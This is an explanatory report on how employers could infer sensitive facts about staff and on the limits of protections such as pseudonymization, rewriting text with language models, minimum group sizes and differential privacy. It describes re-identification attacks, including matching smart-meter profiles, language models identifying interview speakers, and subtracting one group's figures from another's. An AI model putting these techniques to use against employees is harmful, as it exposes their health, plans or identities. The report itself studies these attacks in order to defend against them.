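This average can be misleading in a workplace. Suppose an office in Leeds has 100 employees, of whom 50 are women and 90 have no chronic illness. A program that answered "Leeds", "female" and "no chronic illness" for everyone, without reading any text, would get 100, 50 and 90 answers right. Its accuracy would be 80%, but it would miss everyone with a chronic illness. Employers already know where their staff work and how old they are, so inference threatens employees mainly by revealing facts such as illness, religion or pregnancy. Accuracy should be judged separately for each of these facts.

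Newer models are often better at such guesses, but a model's size doesn't reliably predict its accuracy. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on more text generally inferred attributes more accurately. Yet Llama-2-13B, with 40 layers, did worse than several models with fewer layers. These are associations among a few models that differ in many ways, so they don't establish what causes the improvement.

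Stress and personality are harder to infer than location because the truth is less definite. A researcher can give employees a questionnaire and train a model to predict their answers from their work records. But even a perfect model would predict only what employees write on the questionnaire, and employees who think their manager will see the results may not answer honestly.

Work records offer many clues about stress, but most have other explanations. An employee who sends email at 11 p.m. might be overwhelmed, or she might have left at three to pick up her son and finished her work after he was asleep. A change from her own routine would be better evidence than a comparison with colleagues, but a new project or manager could cause the same change. Sometimes a model doesn't have to infer such things because people state them outright, as some scientists did in Anthropic's interviews when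 they admitted to doubting their technical skills.

A manager who believes Joan is stressed might lighten her workload or pass her over for promotion. EU law bans some systems that infer employees' emotions at work, even if the systems are accurate.

### Resignation and organizing

Researchers have studied resignation more than most other intentions because employers keep records of who leaves. *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (2023) defines the task as estimating

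P(Yᵢ = 1 | Hᵢᵗ)

the probability that employee i leaves, given the employee's history H over a period t. That history can include pay, promotions and length of service as well as activity at work.

Employees' ties to colleagues can also help predict whether they will leave. *Network Contagion in Financial Labor Markets* (2025), a study of turnover in Hong Kong, cites earlier findings that employees are more likely to leave if they are on the edge of the network or have ties to people who have left. It also reports that studies of companies' internal communication networks predicted turnover better when they included such network features. Email metadata could therefore help an employer predict departures even if nobody mentioned leaving.

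A real effect can still be a poor basis for suspecting anyone. Suppose 5% of employees normally leave within six months, and a close colleague's departure doubles that risk to 10%. Of 40 employees whose close colleague recently left, about four will leave and 36 will stay. If Joan's lunch companion, E-0358, resigned, Joan's score would rise even though she had done nothing, and she could not lower it.

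Predictions don't always require an employer's data. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025) uses public career profiles and companies' financial statements to estimate who will leave in a coming period, such as the next six months, so a recruiter could try the same thing. But results from career profiles don't show how much an employer would learn from badge swipes or chat.

All these models learn from departures rather than intentions. An employee who planned to resign in March but changed her mind after a pay rise appears in the data as someone who stayed. Another who had no plans to leave may do so when a recruiter calls. Unless the records separate resignations from dismissals, the model will also learn to predict dismissals. A high score therefore means that people with similar histories have often left, which is weaker than evidence that a particular employee has decided to leave.

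Union organizing is even harder to predict. Companies have records of thousands of departures but few past campaigns to learn from, and they know only about the organizers who were discovered. Several employees from different departments who start talking in the evenings may be forming a union or a football team, and their metadata could look identical in either case. None of these studies of turnover, skills or assistants tested whether a model can identify employees who are organizing, so they don't support a vendor's claim that its model can. An employer who read the content of the messages might not need a prediction, but organizers who expect that have good reason to talk elsewhere.

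### Access, understanding and belief

Work systems record employees' actions, and an observer has to infer from those actions what an employee knows or thinks. Some actions are much better evidence than others. Suppose the merger files include a comparison of the two companies' pension schemes.

| What the record shows | What it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Joan has permission to open the folder | She could find the comparison | Whether she knows the folder exists |
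| The file stayed open on her screen for 12 minutes | She probably saw some of it | Whether she read it or went to make coffee |
| She asked a colleague what "defined benefit" means | She had met the term and was unsure of it | Whether she understood the answer |
| She corrected an error in a pension calculation | She understands that calculation | Whether she knows what the comparison is for |
| She wrote "Great news!" under the merger announcement | She was willing to say so publicly | Whether she meant it |

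Watanabe and Ishimaru's Slack test relied partly on which channels employees had joined, because employees can learn from messages they didn't write. But channel membership is the weakest kind of evidence, because it doesn't show what an employee read, and she may have muted the channel years ago.

It is harder to infer what employees believe than what they understand, because people choose their words for an audience. An employee who thinks her manager reads the company chat has a reason to praise a merger there and complain about it at home. A model could summarize her messages perfectly and still be wrong about her opinion. Collecting more of her chat messages wouldn't help, because she would have written them all with her manager in mind.

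## Redaction, changing pseudonyms and reporting by group

Most protections for workplace data change only the copy that other people see. A company masks names in survey comments or averages working hours by team, passes the result to an analyst or manager, and keeps the originals. This may stop the recipient from learning about Joan Birtles, but the company can still look her up in the originals.

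### Collecting less and deleting early

Collecting less data and deleting it early are the only measures here that also limit the employer, because they leave no original records for anyone to search, leak or re-identify. Redacting survey comments limits the employer only if it also destroys the unredacted versions.

These measures also make all three kinds of inference harder. If Joan's company kept hourly counts of people on each floor and deleted its door logs after two weeks, last winter's data would no longer show when she left, who walked out with her or whether her routine had changed.

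Early deletion also makes the remaining records harder to recognize. Cretu, Rusu and de Montjoye (2024) tried to match households' electricity records from one period with those from the next (*Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning*). Their program found the right household among 5,139 in 55.5% of cases when each period lasted one week, 73.6% when it lasted two weeks and 84.2% when it lasted four.

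Deletion works only if it reaches every copy, including backups, analysts' exports and anything a vendor holds. It can't undo what a manager has already learned. It also removes records the company may need later. For example, a company that deletes door logs after two weeks can't use them to investigate a theft that someone reports after a month.

### Changing the codes

An employer that wants to keep individual records can re-pseudonymize them, giving each person a new code at regular intervals. Joan might be E-4471 this week and E-7032 next week. Someone who identifies her in one week then gets only that week's records. Changing codes also blocks attacks that rely on totals over a longer period. In an example from Cretu and colleagues, an observer who knows that Ms. Doe used 883 kWh of electricity in December can find her records if she has one code for the whole month, but not if her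 code changes every week.

Energy companies use this method when sharing smart-meter data. To test whether a program could undo it, researchers obtained hourly electricity readings from the supplier EDF UK. They adapted the matching technique from the study of phone contacts, which had the same lead author, and trained a neural network on 40 weeks of data to match each household's weekly profile with the nearest one from the week before.

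The nearest profile belonged to the right household 54.5% of the time, and the right household's profile was among the ten nearest 81.9% of the time. The best earlier method was right 14.7% of the time, and a random guess would be right 0.02% of the time. The network did almost as well (52.2%) on 5,139 households that were not in its training data, so an attacker could train it on other people's data. Among 67,309 households, it matched 29.2% correctly. Adding gas readings raised the original success rate from 54.5% to 73.4%.

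An attacker has to link three pairs of consecutive weeks to reassemble a month of a household's data. Cretu and colleagues estimate the chance of this as 0.545³, or about 16%, compared with 0.3% for the best earlier method. The calculation treats the three matches as independent, but households with very regular habits are probably easy to match every time, so the true chance could be higher.

An attacker can also tell which matches to trust by checking how much closer the nearest profile is than the second nearest. With electricity and gas data, one threshold kept 63.3% of the correct matches and only 5% of the wrong ones. The paper reports that this would identify 39.8% of households, but 63.3% of the 73.4% matched correctly is about 46%.

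Making the readings less precise helped little unless it also made them much less useful. Rounding to two significant digits lowered the success rate for electricity only to 53.8%. Rounding to one digit lowered it to 30.0%, but turned 84% of the readings into 0, 0.1 or 0.2 kWh, which is too coarse to show whether a household had cut its use by a few percent.

An hourly count of someone's keystrokes or messages has the same form as an electricity record, so an observer could try the same attack on it. As with the phone attack that still worked after 20 weeks, a company's smaller size would make matching easier, but colleagues' shared routines would make it harder. Electricity use reflects a household's appliances as well as its habits, so households may be easier to tell apart than employees. Researchers do not appear to have tested the attack on work logs, so its success rate in an office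 is unknown.

Work files may also contain simpler clues. If each row still lists a department and office, anyone looking for Joan's new code only has to consider the four payroll employees in Leeds. The half-hour meetings every Monday would also reveal her manager's new code.

Within a single week, a changing code protects Joan no better than a permanent one, because her colleague needed only one week of records to identify her, find her friend and guess at her plans. The changing codes also kept the company's analysts from seeing whether anyone's workload had grown over the year.

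### Redacting and rewriting text

Masking names in text leaves most of the clues that language models use to identify writers. A model can instead rewrite the text in more general terms. Joan's survey comment might become "Since a recent change of systems I've handled a busy period without enough help, and nobody asked us before changing a deadline." This would be much harder to trace to her, but also less useful to her employer, which could no longer tell which deadline had caused the problem.

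Li and colleagues, who had judged 53 of Anthropic's interviews re-identifiable, measured both effects. They processed the 53 transcripts in several ways and had three language models with web search try to identify the speakers. To measure usefulness, they checked how often another model could still link a fact about the speaker's background to something the speaker had reported or believed, counting the pairs it recovered from each transcript. The ranges below cover the three attacking models.

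| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Pairs of facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar details (Presidio) | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting, an earlier method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 2–7 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |
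| Random word replacement, weakest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |

The detailed instructions told the model what to preserve as well as what to change. They left about twice as many speakers identifiable as the brief instructions did. An employer that asks an assistant to anonymize comments "without losing any important information" may get a similar result.

In the repeated method, one model guesses personal attributes from the text and another rewrites it to prevent those guesses. The two repeat these steps until the guesses fail or the process reaches a limit. The method normally covers eight attributes, such as age, location and occupation. AURA first uses a model with web search to look for other details that could identify the speaker. It then runs the same loop to find the risky phrases, generates several sets of replacements for only those phrases, and selects the version that reveals least.

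Most of the gain in privacy seems to come from the search for additional clues. When AURA covered only the eight standard attributes, the attackers identified 3 to 14 speakers, compared with 0 to 7 across the versions that looked for more. Replacing only the risky phrases helped preserve meaning. With the same eight attributes and the same underlying model, AURA kept 6.4 percentage points more of the pairs than repeated rewriting, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 12.7.

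Most of the information AURA lost was about who the speakers were. A version limited to the eight attributes kept 95.1% of the facts about their experiences and views, but only 75.3% of the facts about their backgrounds. An employer could therefore lose little if it wants to know what staff think, but much more if it wants to compare the views of payroll and sales.

Rewriting can also change what people said. Human reviewers judged 86.9% of 122 rewritten passages faithful to the original. In a staff survey, an unfaithful rewrite might lead managers to respond to a complaint that nobody made.

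Other tests show that privacy and usefulness have to be measured together. *Redakto* (2026) reports that redacted legal and medical texts were about as useful as the originals for the tasks tested. Presidio also preserved nearly everything in the interviews, but at least half of the speakers were still identifiable or close to it. *AgentStealth* (2025) reports that its rewriting method scored 16.9% higher for anonymity than an earlier method at the same level of usefulness, so a better method can improve the trade-off without removing it.

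Li and colleagues chose their 53 interviews because models could already identify the speakers, so the rates would be lower for typical interviews. But their attackers searched only the web. A colleague might know who trained the newest member of the payroll team, which AURA's search would not find. An employer could instead have a model search its internal records for such clues. It could run the model on its own computers to avoid sending the comments to another company, since AURA worked about as well with models that anyone can download.

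Even a perfect rewrite of a comment would hide only its author, so readers would still learn that someone in the company felt overworked. An employer that kept the original comment could also see who had written it.

### Altering networks and sensor data

A company that shares a map of who emails whom can't redact it like text, because the pattern of links may itself identify people. It can add links, delete them or rewire them by making pairs of contacts swap partners. In *The anonymization problem in social networks*, De Jong, van der Loo and Takes (2024) compared these three methods on simulated networks and found that random deletion generally worked best. Deletion leaves people with fewer contacts, which makes them less likely to be unique. Adding or rewiring links sometimes made more people unique.

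The researchers assumed that an observer knows how many contacts a person has and how many links exist among those contacts. They counted a person as anonymous if at least one other person had the same two numbers. This is a weak standard, since an observer who narrows the search to two people has an even chance of guessing right.

The best method for choosing which links to delete favored those whose removal would affect many unique people. When it could delete 5% of the links, it made on average 4.8 times as many people anonymous as random deletion did. When everyone had to be anonymous, it preserved about 14 times as many links.

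Dense networks remained difficult to anonymize. In the manufacturing company's email network, most people were unique at the start. Deleting 5% of the links did little to anonymize them, and making everyone anonymous left only a small fraction of the links.

De Jong and colleagues measured how useful anonymized networks remained to analysts by checking whether each network's properties stayed within 5% of their original values. Full anonymization changed most properties by more than that in most networks. With the 5% limit on deletions, many networks kept their main groups and their most central people, but the share of people's contacts who were also in touch with each other usually changed by more than 5%. An analyst could probably still see which departments work together, but might underestimate how closely knit each team is.

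Deleting links does little to protect a person's ties once someone has identified them. If Joan's colleague recognized her in the altered network, some of her contacts would be missing, but the rest would be real. Adding false links would at least give him a reason to doubt the contacts he saw. Email times and message counts could also identify her if the company left them in the file.

Sensor data pose a similar problem, because the measurements that show how someone feels may also show who they are. In *Toward Privacy-Enhancing Ambulatory-Based Well-Being Monitoring*, Pranjal, Seshadri and colleagues studied 212 hospital workers who wore sensors that recorded their voices, physiology and activity. The researchers had 69 measurements per person per day, plus each person's daily rating of their own anxiety. They wanted to hide the workers' identities while keeping enough information to tell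 whether someone's anxiety was high or low.

They first ranked the measurements by how much they differed between people and kept only the 20 that differed least, such as some measures of sleep and loudness. They then used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and rebuilds it. Its training minimized

L = αL(rebuild) + γL(anxiety) − bL(identity)

where each L on the right measures error at one task, and α, γ and b are weights of zero or more. The minus sign rewards the network for making identification less accurate. The table shows the results for a random forest, the more accurate of the two classifiers they tested.

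| Data | Correct person, out of 212 | Correct anxiety level |
|---|---|---|
| All 69 measurements | 93.3% | 72.4% |
| The 20 least distinctive | 50.2% | 64.1% |
| All 69, after the autoencoder | 37.1% | 64.7% |
| Both steps | 35.3% | 64.9% |

With the simpler classifier, logistic regression, the two steps together reduced identification from 81.2% to 10.6% and the accuracy for anxiety from 66.5% to 64.7%. But an attacker would choose the better classifier, which still had an identification rate of 35.3%, about 75 times that of random guessing. Its drop in accuracy from 72.4% to 64.9% was also larger than it looks. If half the ratings counted as high, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the drop would remove a third of the classifier's advantage over chance.

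This is one of the few tests of such a method on employees. The method protects their identities but deliberately preserves information about their anxiety, so anyone who did identify a worker would also learn about that worker's anxiety, which the worker might most want to keep private.

### Minimum group sizes

Reporting by group removes individual rows. A manager sees that a team averaged 45 hours a week, but not how many hours each person worked. The software withholds results for groups below a minimum size because an average of two or three people reveals a lot about each of them.

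Viva Insights has two such limits, according to Microsoft's *Configure manager settings*. The minimum team size determines which managers can see insights about their teams, and the minimum group size determines which results the software displays. Administrators can raise either limit but can't set it below five. The team count includes the manager, so a manager with four employees can qualify. The default minimum for access to team figures on the use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant is ten, but administrators can lower it to five, according to Microsoft's *Manager insights now in Viva Insights web app*.

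These limits don't cover tables that give analysts one coded row per employee. If the company enables an opt-out, employees can exclude measures of their email, meetings, calls and chats from those rows. Microsoft says the opt-out doesn't apply to group results, queries about meetings or data on Copilot use. Analysts who moved data into Power BI, Microsoft's charting program, could once choose an option that automatically enforced the minimum group size. In a notice reposted by Pupuweb, Microsoft said it would retire this option by mid-May 2026 and keep the one that imports individual rows.

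Comparing two groups can expose someone even when each group is large enough to report. Suppose a team of six averages 47 hours a week, and its five full-time members average 45. Both groups meet a minimum of five. The team worked 6 × 47 = 282 hours in total, and the full-time members worked 5 × 45 = 225, so the sixth person, who is supposed to be part-time, worked 57 hours. If the software had rounded both averages to the nearest hour, that person's hours could be anywhere from 51.5 to 62.5, but a reader could still tell that they worked far more than the full-time average.

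Survey products include rules to prevent this kind of subtraction. By default, Microsoft's staff-survey product, Viva Glint, requires five responses before it shows a score and ten before it shows comments, according to Microsoft's *Understand Viva Glint confidentiality and suppression in reports*. Viva Glint also hides the next smallest group if the groups below the minimum contain fewer than two respondents in total.

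Microsoft's *Understanding Viva Glint confidentiality* gives the example of a manager whose four teams gave one, zero, five and seven responses. The manager can see the combined score for all 13 respondents. If the software also showed the scores for the teams with five and seven responses, the manager could subtract them from the combined score to find the one remaining respondent's answer. The software therefore also hides the score for the team with five responses, so the manager can calculate only an average for six people.

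If the two smallest teams had one response each, the software would hide only those two teams' results. The manager could then calculate the average of those two responses. If both people had given the lowest possible score, the average would reveal both answers.

Glint makes an exception when the group it would otherwise hide has at least 400 responses. One person's answer hardly affects the average of that many responses, so rounding should normally conceal it. Workday's survey product, Peakon, compares overlapping groups directly. In an example from Workday's *Reference*, one group contains the 49 people who report to a country manager, and another contains the same 49 plus the manager. If the company requires overlapping groups to differ by at least two people, Peakon hides one of these two groups.

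Comments are harder to protect with a minimum group size, because Glint counts the people who answered the survey, not the people who commented. In one of Microsoft's examples, 13 people respond and their manager can read the four comments they left. Glint shows comments word for word, so someone who knows the team may recognize a writer's complaint or turn of phrase.

Minimum group sizes also don't always stop an employer from seeing individual answers. Microsoft's *How Viva Glint protects your privacy* states that a company's administrator may be able to see who gave which answers, even in a confidential survey, unless the company has switched off this access for that survey. The privacy statement at the start of the survey is meant to tell employees whether administrators have this access.

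Rules that compare two groups at a time may also miss what a reader could learn from many results together. In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) attacked sets of counts calculated from US census data. If the counts are possible only when a person has a particular attribute, their program infers that the person has it. Otherwise, it estimates how likely that is. At a setting that gave one false positive per 1,000 negative cases, the program found 14% of the positive cases, even though the researchers had published fewer counts than there were people in the data.

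The attack works only if the observer knows the person's other attributes, knows that nobody else in the data shares all of them, and has a similar dataset to learn from. A manager may know the first two from working with the team, and an analyst could use last year's survey as the similar dataset. Mao and colleagues conclude that grouping alone isn't enough, and that organizations should test their statistics before release and protect them with a formal method, such as adding noise under differential privacy.

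## Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the probability of any published result. The limit holds whatever the observer already knows. A minimum group size blocks only some kinds of subtraction, and changing the codes blocks only some kinds of matching, so an observer who knows something the company didn't expect may still learn about individual employees.

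Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith set out the definition in 2006. It applies to a process M that takes a dataset and produces a partly random result, such as a headcount plus a random number. Let D be a company's records and D′ the same records without Joan Birtles's data. M is ε-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible results, and also with D and D′ swapped. The inequality has to hold for every employee and for every dataset the company might have had.

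The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 10.5% more likely with Joan's data than without it. At ε = 1, a result can be up to 2.7 times as likely. The EU regulators' test for inference also compares what someone can learn with and without one person's records, and differential privacy sets a numerical limit on that difference. In draft guidelines, NIST (2023) compares the real world with one in which the person lives off the grid in a cabin and nobody knows she exists. Any result should be about equally likely in both.

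Differential privacy is a property of the process that produces a figure, so readers can't confirm it from the figure alone. A published count of 141 late workers looks the same whether the company added noise or miscounted.

### From ε to an observer's belief

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that Joan worked after 8 p.m. last week, which is odds of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a published result multiplies those odds by how much likelier the result is if she did than if she didn't. Differential privacy limits that multiplier to e^ε, so the manager's belief can rise to at most

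e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The same rule limits an observer who starts from a different belief, such as a 5% suspicion that Joan plans to resign.

| ε | Highest belief, starting at 50% | Highest belief, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 51.4% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.4% |

These ceilings apply even to a manager who knows every other employee's record. Most observers know much less and would usually learn less, so the table doesn't show how often a real attack would succeed.

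*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that the privacy parameters limit how well an attacker can test a hypothesis about someone's confidential data. At ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 5% of the people who didn't work late can correctly flag at most 13.6% of those who did.

NIST's draft describes an ε of 1 or less as a cautious setting that gives strong protection in most cases. Many organizations have used values between 1 and 20. According to the draft, experiments show that values near the top of that range don't always provide meaningful privacy.

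### Sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

How much noise a company needs depends on the statistic's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data could change it:

Δ = max |f(D) − f(D′)|

Here f is the statistic, and the maximum covers every pair of datasets that differ in one person's data. A count of people who worked after 8 p.m. has a sensitivity of 1 because one person can change it by at most one. The total of late hours has a sensitivity of 20 if the company counts at most 20 hours per person.

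The Laplace mechanism adds a random number x, drawn with probability density

(1/2b) e^(−|x|/b), where b = Δ/ε

Small values of x are the most likely, and larger ones quickly become rare. Removing Joan changes the true count by at most Δ, which changes the density at any published value by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b). Since b is Δ/ε, that factor is e^ε, the maximum the definition allows.

The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × b. For the count of late workers at ε = 1, that is about 1.4 people, and the published figure will be within three of the true count 95% of the time. If 140 people worked late, the company might publish 141 or 138. The same noise would make the count for a team of eight too inaccurate to use, since a true figure of two might appear as four or minus one.

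The company can replace a count of minus one with zero without weakening the protection, because anyone could make that change without seeing the original data. But replacing negative counts with zero makes small counts too high on average, so someone who added up the adjusted figures for a hundred small teams would overestimate how many people worked late.

### A year of weekly reports

Each additional result about the same people weakens their privacy protection. Under basic composition, the ε values add up, so ten results at ε = 0.1 together have an ε of at most 1. Organizations often call the total a privacy budget.

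If Joan's employer publishes the late-work count every week and keeps the year's total ε at 1, each report gets an ε of 1/52, and the standard deviation of the noise rises from 1.4 to about 74 people. That makes the figure useless for a team of eight. In a workforce of 10,000, 74 people are less than 1% of the staff, but if only 600 of them work late, 74 is still 12% of the count. Publishing less often would reduce the standard deviation to about 17 people for monthly reports and 6 for quarterly ones.

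Basic composition assumes that every report exposes Joan as much as it possibly could. More precise accounting methods, such as zero-concentrated differential privacy, allow less noise because this almost never happens in all 52 reports. With noise drawn from a bell curve, a standard deviation of about 35 would be enough for the weekly reports. That is half as much as before, but still too much for a small team's results to be useful.

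Such a guarantee usually includes a number, δ (delta), added to the right-hand side of the inequality. The figure of 35 assumes a δ of 1 in 100,000. NIST's draft warns that δ must be much smaller than one divided by the number of people. In a company of 1,000, a program that published the entire record of one employee picked at random could satisfy the definition if δ were slightly above 1 in 1,000. The more precise methods avoid this failure, and their users choose a δ only when converting the result for comparison.

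The same protection can have very different values of ε depending on the choice of δ. In NIST's example, one guarantee has an ε of 1.45 with a δ of 1 in 100 and an ε of 4.39 with a δ of 10⁻²⁰. A company can truthfully advertise the lower ε, but customers can't compare it with another product's ε without knowing δ for both.

### One event, one link or one employee

A stated ε means little unless the reader also knows the unit of privacy, which defines what counts as a person's data. NIST's draft suggests that this choice is in many ways more important than ε. In its example, a coffee stand sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. Protecting single purchases hides whether she bought one more or one fewer, but not that she bought hundreds.

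Much of what matters at work is habitual, so it affects the data week after week. Joan's employer might give each week's report its own ε of 1 and truthfully say that it protects every employee's data for that week. But the random noise largely averages out over a year. When nobody else on Joan's team of eight ever works late, the average published count of late workers will be close to 1 if she works late every week and close to 0 if she never does. The standard error is only 0.2, so her manager could tell which is true with near certainty.

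The unit of protection matters even more in a map of who works with whom. In a network of 500 employees, adding or removing one link changes the total number of ties by 1, but removing one employee can change it by up to 499, because that person might be tied to everyone else. At ε = 1, the noise added to protect a link would have a standard deviation of 1.4 ties, while the noise added to protect an employee would have one of about 706. If the network has 2,000 close ties, the larger amount of noise would make even the total unreliable.

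Link-level protection would make it hard to tell whether Joan and E-0358 are friends, but it wouldn't protect the fact that Joan has dozens of contacts while her neighbor has two. If she has 40 ties, the guarantee for all of them together is weaker, with an ε 40 times as large as for one. Someone trying to pick out a well-connected union organizer would be looking for people with many contacts.

Limiting how much each employee can contribute to a statistic reduces the noise needed to protect all of that employee's data. For example, if each person can add up to five to a weekly count of evenings worked, protecting an employee's whole week at ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 7. Counting at most two evenings per person reduces this to about 3, but also hides the difference between someone who stays late twice a week and someone who does so every night.

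Limits are harder to apply to networks, because each tie belongs to two people. Suppose the company leaves out everyone with more than 20 ties. If it deleted Joan's data, any colleague tied to her who had 21 ties would drop to 20 and return to the count, along with those 20 ties. One employee's data could therefore still change the total by far more than 20, and the company would need a more careful rule.

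### Central and local noise

These examples all use the central model, in which the employer holds the real records and adds noise only to what it releases. *Models Matter* (2024), a study of how to give people accurate expectations of differential privacy, warns that hackers or insiders could misuse such a database unless other security protects it. The people in the data also have to trust whoever runs the database.

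In the local model, each person's phone or computer adds noise to their data before sending it. OpenDP's *The Local Model* points out that this protects people even if someone intercepts the data or the organization collecting it is untrustworthy, but the organization gets much less accurate totals.

A simple local method for yes-or-no questions is randomized response. Each laptop checks whether its user worked after 8 p.m., then reports the truth with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise. At ε = 1, it tells the truth 73.1% of the time. Joan could always say that a report about her was one of the false ones. If a share r of the laptops report late work, the company can estimate the true share as

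(r − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

For example, if 320 of 1,000 laptops report late work, the estimate is that about 110 people, or 11%, worked late. The table compares the error of such estimates with the error of a central count at the same ε.

| Employees | Standard deviation, central noise | Standard deviation, local noise |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4 people | 2.7 people |
| 1,000 | 1.4 people | 30 people |
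| 10,000 | 1.4 people | 96 people |

For one report on a large workforce, a standard deviation of 96 people may be acceptable. But if the company used this method every week and spread ε = 1 over the year, each weekly estimate for 10,000 employees would have a standard deviation of about 5,200 people, more than half the workforce.

Microsoft has used local noise to measure how long Windows users spend in particular apps, according to *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* by the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines. The system has an ε of 1.672 for each six-hour period. By basic composition, ε is about 6.7 for a full day, so the guarantee for a work habit repeated across periods is much weaker than for a single period.

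Local noise would give employees less protection from their employer than it gives Windows users from Microsoft. An employer that runs the mail server already has the true time of every message, and one that manages the laptops could install software that reads the data before noise is added. The local model therefore makes most sense for information the employer doesn't already have, such as answers to a survey about stress.

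### Private synthetic data

Analysts often want individual records they can explore instead of a fixed set of totals. A company can offer them synthetic data, which consists of invented records with roughly the same statistical patterns as the real ones. Synthetic data can still expose employees, because a program that fits the real data too closely can reproduce an unusual employee's record almost exactly.

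Differential privacy can limit this risk. In a simple version, the company counts how many employees have each combination of details, adds noise to the counts, and generates invented employees to match them. The invented rows have the same ε as the noisy counts, however many rows the company generates.

The loss of accuracy depends on how finely the data divide people. If a company of 1,000 records department, office and whether someone works late, there might be 100 combinations with an average of ten people each. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would leave the broad pattern intact. Adding 20 job roles would raise the number of combinations to 2,000, with an average of half a person each, and the noise would swamp the real counts. More advanced methods reduce the loss by choosing which patterns to preserve, but they can't preserve every rare combination, because rare combinations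 often identify people.

Synthetic datasets released in practice have tended to use high values of ε. For example, Israel's Ministry of Health released a dataset of births with an ε of 9.98, and Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration released one on victims and perpetrators of human trafficking with an ε of 12. Neither dataset describes a workforce. At such values, the formal limit on how confident an observer could become is close to certainty.

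### Training models on private data

An employer might also train a language model on staff emails, and the model could later repeat parts of them. Ordinary training calculates how each example would change the model's internal numbers and combines these changes. DP-SGD, the usual private method, limits the size of each example's change, which sets the sensitivity, and adds noise to the combined change.

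In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a one-billion-parameter Google language model from scratch, with an ε of at most 2. They tested about a million passages from the training data by giving the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, either exact or approximate, but did detect it in every non-private Gemma model they compared.

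The protection made the model much less capable. It scored 11.24 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 39.75 for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size. Sinha and colleagues judge it roughly comparable to non-private models from five years earlier. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, which may explain some of the gap.

Most employers would instead adapt an existing model, which is called fine-tuning. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports how accurate two small models were on two tests after ordinary and private fine-tuning. AG tests whether a model can sort news stories by topic, and MNLI tests whether it can tell how two sentences are logically related.

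| Model and test | Without differential privacy | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, AG | 90.1% | 75.3% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MNLI | 79.5% | 46.2% | 48.3% |
| VaultGemma-1B, AG | 90.7% | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| VaultGemma-1B, MNLI | 59.9% | 36.3% | 37.7% |

MNLI has three answer choices, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time, and the private version of VaultGemma hardly did better. Relaxing ε from 3 to 8 recovered very little accuracy in any of the four cases. Accuracy fell much less for sorting news stories, which suggests that an employer could sort support tickets privately more easily than it could train an assistant to reason about them. Both models are very small by 2026 standards, so the losses may differ for larger ones.

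The unit of privacy matters here too. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens and counts repeated sequences separately. If Joan mentioned her leave in 30 emails that ended up in 30 sequences, such a guarantee would protect each mention but not necessarily the fact they all reveal. Private fine-tuning protects only the data used for fine-tuning, and Sinha and colleagues warn that it doesn't remove anything the model memorized earlier.

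Each update to VaultGemma combined about 518,000 sequences, so the noise was small relative to their total effect. A small employer with 100,000 suitable messages couldn't fill even one such batch without repeating messages.

Microsoft has used differentially private training on office communications. According to Ted, the feature that suggests replies to messages in its Office tools has an ε of 4. Microsoft doesn't specify the unit of data this ε covers, but another of its posts suggests a general policy of ε = 4 for each user's data over six months, which would be a much broader unit than a single message.

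### Uses on workforce data

The best-documented uses on workforce data are statistics about whole labor markets, and none of them is a dashboard for managers.

| Release | ε | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn's lists of top employers | 4.8 for each month's reports | One hire |
| OnTheMap, on where US workers live and work | 8.6 | One person in the data |
| US statistics on graduates' jobs and earnings | 3 | One person in the data |
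| Team figures in Microsoft's Viva Insights | Not stated | Not stated |

*A Members First Approach to Enabling LinkedIn's Labor Market Insights at Scale* (Rogers, Rivera Cardoso et al., 2020) describes LinkedIn's lists of employers that are hiring in a country, region or industry. The system counts each employer's hires over three months and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4. It then publishes up to 20 employers whose noisy counts are above roughly 40. Each report has an ε of 1.2, and a hire appears in four reports a month, so the total ε for the month is 4.8.

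That monthly figure understates the total because each monthly report covers three months, so the same hire appears in three rounds. Ted puts the total at 14.4. LinkedIn also publishes lists of the most available jobs, with the same ε again. Ted notes that simple addition gives only a loose upper limit, which better accounting would probably lower. The protection covers one hire, not a person's whole career, though at least 95% of LinkedIn's users had no more than one hire in any three-month period.

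LinkedIn's list of in-demand skills has no overall differential privacy guarantee because, before adding noise to the final counts, Rogers and colleagues filtered out very common skills using a method that wasn't differentially private. A single unprotected step can prevent a company from stating an ε for the whole process.

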